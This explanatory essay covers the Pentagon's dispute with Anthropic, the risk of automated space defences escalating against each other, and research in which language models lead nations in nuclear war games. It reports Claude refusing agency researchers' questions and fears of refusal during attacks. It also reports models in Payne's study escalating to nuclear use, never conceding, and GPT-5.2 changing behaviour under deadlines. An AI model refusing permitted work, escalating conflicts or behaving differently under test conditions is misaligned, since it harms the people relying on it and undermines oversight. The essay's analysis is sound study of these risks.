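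Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* gives conflicting accounts of a conversation in early December 2025 between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

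According to Futurism, relaying a Washington Post report, the question was about a nuclear-armed ICBM, and a defence official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. Amodei's actual words remain uncertain because the accounts come from the two parties to the dispute.

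The Pentagon's objection is sound if its version is accurate, because a telephone call to a supplier could take longer than the time available for a decision. If Anthropic's version is accurate, the company had settled the matter in advance, though its spokesperson's statement does not specify whether the exception covered firing without human approval or only tasks such as analysing sensor data.

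Michael explained his position on a podcast in March. WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) reports that he imagined having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A missile launched from China would take far longer than that to reach the United States, so he presumably meant one stage of the attack. He said that a human operator might be unable to tell what they were aiming at, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and target a weapon already on the attack.

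That is a good argument for automation once defenders know that the object is a weapon. In the boost phase they often do not know, and a rocket on its way to space may be carrying a satellite. Michael's other example was a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. It could have saved lives at Tower 22, but only if it could tell the attacking drone from the friendly one.

Anthropic replied by pointing to an earlier statement that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei justified the limit on weapons by saying that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Neither side has explained publicly what Claude would do during those 90 seconds. Patriot and Aegis have been able to fire automatically for decades without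 a language model, and Golden Dome could use one to sort intelligence reports while simpler software controlled the interceptors.

In March 2026 the Pentagon issued two decisions, under separate laws, declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and restricting defence contractors' use of its products. A federal court in California rejected one decision in August and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply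 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited.

A model that refuses at the wrong moment is a hazard when a defence has only seconds to act. Testing could reveal some refusals beforehand, and a simpler backup could take over if one occurred. The same tests would also have to check whether the model complies with mistaken orders.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been moving its work elsewhere. Michael confirmed in September that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

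## War games with fast automated forces

Supporters of Golden Dome usually discuss an automatic defence that fires at missiles. If China or Russia had one too, the two defences could also react to each other and exchange fire before either government knew that anything had gone wrong. This is the strongest strategic objection to letting machines decide to fire, because it applies even if both systems follow their rules.

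### How two defences could start a battle

In this invented example, countries A and B both keep interceptors in orbit, and each defence takes 20 seconds to detect a launch and respond.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software on one of A's satellites misclassifies a routine manoeuvre by one of B's as an attack, and fires an interceptor |
| 20 | B's defence fires two: one at the interceptor and one at the satellite that launched it |
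| 40 | A's defence detects two hostile launches, which is enough to release six interceptors |
| 60 | B's defence again fires two for each launch, so twelve |
| 120 | An officer in A is still checking whether the first manoeuvre was an attack |

After one minute the defences had fired 21 interceptors because of one mistake. Sensible people could have approved the rules behind all the later shots, since B was under fire and by then A was too. Neither defence could detect that the other was responding to an error.

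Such an exchange dies out or grows depending on r, the average number of shots that each shot provokes. If r is below 1, a single mistake leads to 1 ÷ (1 − r) shots in all, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1.5, the total reaches 171 after ten rounds of replies, which take 200 seconds, unless one side runs out of interceptors first.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a country does something it did not intend, such as A's first shot. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses a line that matters to its opponent. B would do this if the satellite it fired at also carried sensors that warn A of nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation can link events so tightly that one action causes the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in.

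Speed can also affect leaders' choices before the fighting starts, because leaders who expect to lose a fast war within minutes have a reason to strike first or to give their machines more freedom. The US think tank CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that people might lose control of escalation and find such a war harder to end. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for this danger.

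No two automated defences have fought like this, so the argument relies on reasoning and on smaller incidents. The closest incident is probably the F-16 pilot's shot at a Patriot radar in 2003, which ended after one missile. Automatic manoeuvres by two satellites could conflict in a similar way, though without weapons. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident. This is reassuring about human decisions but provides little evidence about automated ones, because people have made the decisions in nearly all crises so far.

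### Whether automation can buy time

Horowitz and colleagues also make the best case that automation could make a crisis less dangerous. Sensors already produce more data than people can sort through, and leaders who can't tell what an opponent is doing may assume the worst. Software that sorts the data quickly could show them that no surprise attack is under way. An opponent who knows the software could detect a surprise attack has less reason to try one. Automation can also help communications survive jamming, so leaders spend less time trying to reach their forces.

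These benefits come mostly from automating sensors and communications, whereas the battle in the example came from automating the firing of weapons. A country could automate its sensors and communications and still leave firing to people. Automatic protective responses can also give people more time to decide what to do about a laser attack, because a satellite that closes its shutter in time still works an hour later.

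But according to a footnote in the same paper, automation may help when one side uses it and do harm when both do. Suppose that faster tracking gives a defender 40 more seconds to decide, but the attacker's automation shortens the attack by 60 seconds. The defender then has 20 seconds less than before. The tracking still helps, because without it the defender would have lost the full 60 seconds.

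Faster information also has to be accurate. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn Soviet leaders if the United States was approaching decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leaders already feared, so the program's results reinforced those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display should show what a sensor has measured, such as "flash", rather than an interpretation such as "missile strike". The officer then needs a moment to interpret the measurement, which uses up some of the time the software has saved.

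Countries may also set their systems to avoid different mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about failing to detect a real attack. A system designed to miss no attack will raise more false alarms. If it could also fire, the other side's defence would have to respond to any shots fired because of a false alarm.

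### What one war game can show

War games let people look for such problems before a war starts. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines how automated forces might affect deterrence. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan discusses RAND's war game and explains why the subject needs new thinking. Deterrence has meant people discouraging other people from attacking. With automated forces, people will also have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter people and each other. A threat that would make a general hesitate has no effect on software unless somebody has written a rule for responding to it.

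A single war game is very weak evidence of how often an outcome occurs. If it ends in unintended escalation, the true rate of escalation in games of that kind could still be as low as about 5 per cent, and if it ends peacefully, the rate could be as high as about 95 per cent. The evidence is weaker still because players know that nobody will die, and because the designers choose the crisis and the abilities of the machines. Games are more useful for finding sequences of events that nobody had thought of, which engineers can then test many times in simulation.

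Wong and colleagues recommended running more games at the operational and strategic levels, and assessing whether each new system and way of using it could cause escalation. They also pointed to past cases in which autonomous systems fired on friendly or civilian targets. The record of the Patriot air-defence system shows how often a first mistake might occur, which a game's designer can only assume.

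Later that year, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, described two more RAND experiments, which used an adapted commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles with vehicles in which AI helps the crew understand what is around them. The games simulated battles between companies of ground troops, so they are more useful for studying tactics than how two governments lose control of a crisis. The Mitchell Institute's exercise in January 2026 did concern crises in orbit, but its published conclusions are about the choices people face, not two automatic defences firing at each other.

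### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

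Payne, of King's College London, then ran a longer experiment with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers and played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the opponent's choice for that turn.

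At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16. The table shows how far each model escalated the 14 times it led a country, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
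| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a set final turn, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Testing it only without a deadline would therefore have been misleading about how it behaved with one. However, the games with deadlines also involved different crises, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

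The rule on accidents is the part most relevant to automated defences. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Only the side responsible learned that this was an accident, so it looked deliberate to the other side, as would an interceptor fired by mistake in orbit. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe choice. Some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice, but the main text attributes both cases to accidents.

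The escalation rates are much less useful, because the rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the difference, so a concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes even more. The instructions also describe one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and some scenarios tell the aggressor that the opportunity may not come again. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. The models do differ, but we can't infer from this how often any of them would escalate under other rules. No people played the same game for comparison, and Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding.

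These experiments test strategic choices, not the control of an interceptor. Fire-control software compares a track with a set of criteria, and its typical mistake is to misidentify an object. It doesn't consider its country's reputation or decide whether to bluff. The time available also differs. Payne's models each wrote about 1,200 words per turn, which would take a person roughly five minutes to read. Against a solid-fuel missile, the decision and the interceptor's flight must together fit within 130 seconds. The results are more relevant to an officer who asks a language model whether to switch a defence to automatic. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI to support decisions.

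### Limits on what a machine may target

The simplest way to stop two defences from triggering each other is to reduce the number of shots that each shot causes. In the example, a rule could have allowed B's defence to fire only at an object on course to hit one of B's satellites, and never at the satellite that launched it. B's defence would then have fired once, at A's interceptor. If A's defence had the same rule, it would not have fired back, because B's shot threatened none of A's satellites.

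Under this limit, a satellite that carries several weapons could keep firing until a person authorised an attack on it. The limit also doesn't suit missile defence, where the interceptor has to hit a missile heading for a city. An interceptor on its way to a missile may also pass close enough to another country's satellite to meet that country's criteria for an attack.

An opponent also cannot easily check that the limit exists. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the effects of automation are hard to demonstrate before a crisis because they depend on software. But a limit can work even if the opponent does not know about it, because it prevents the shots that the opponent's defence would have fired back at.

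### Pauses modelled on trading halts

Stock exchanges have had to deal with fast machines reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, after an automated program sold heavily and high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth. An exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Under current US rules, a 7 per cent fall in the main index normally stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes.

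An exchange can halt trading because every trade passes through it and the halt applies to everyone. No institution can halt two countries' weapons in this way, so each country would have to pause its own. A pause by one side may be enough to stop the fighting if the other side's defence fires only in reply. But in a deliberate attack, the side that pauses loses more satellites, and an attacker who knows what triggers the pause can cause one.

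The length of the pause therefore has to suit the weapon. A 15-minute pause would outlast any missile's boost phase. A five-second pause would use up a sixth of the 30 seconds that a boost-phase defence might allow for a decision, and would still be too short for anyone to investigate. A better arrangement would pause only the responses that can wait. The defence could keep intercepting weapons aimed at its own satellites, but after a set number of shots it would need a person's permission to attack anything else, which would give both governments some time to talk.

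### The US and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China are now trying to set up a direct line for AI incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi Jinping supported the idea at talks in California in 2023, but a meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

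The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which describe a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese statement uses the term AI, while the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

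The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had cyber incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

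A mistaken shot in orbit might not qualify as an AI incident, because an interceptor can follow fixed rules without any AI in the current sense. Officials could then lose minutes arguing over whether to use the channel. The two governments could avoid this by defining an incident by what happened, such as an unauthorised weapon launch, whatever kind of software caused it.

Even then, a call could not stop the exchange in the example, which reached 21 shots in one minute. During a pause or after the shooting had stopped, a call could let one side explain a malfunction. It could also help both sides discover that a third country had hacked one of their weapons to start a fight between them, which Horowitz and colleagues call catalytic escalation.

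The other side would still need a reason to believe the explanation, since a real attacker might also claim that a launch was an accident. Evidence it could check would be more persuasive. If A reported a mistake and its interceptor then turned away, B's own sensors could confirm at least that the interceptor was no longer a threat.
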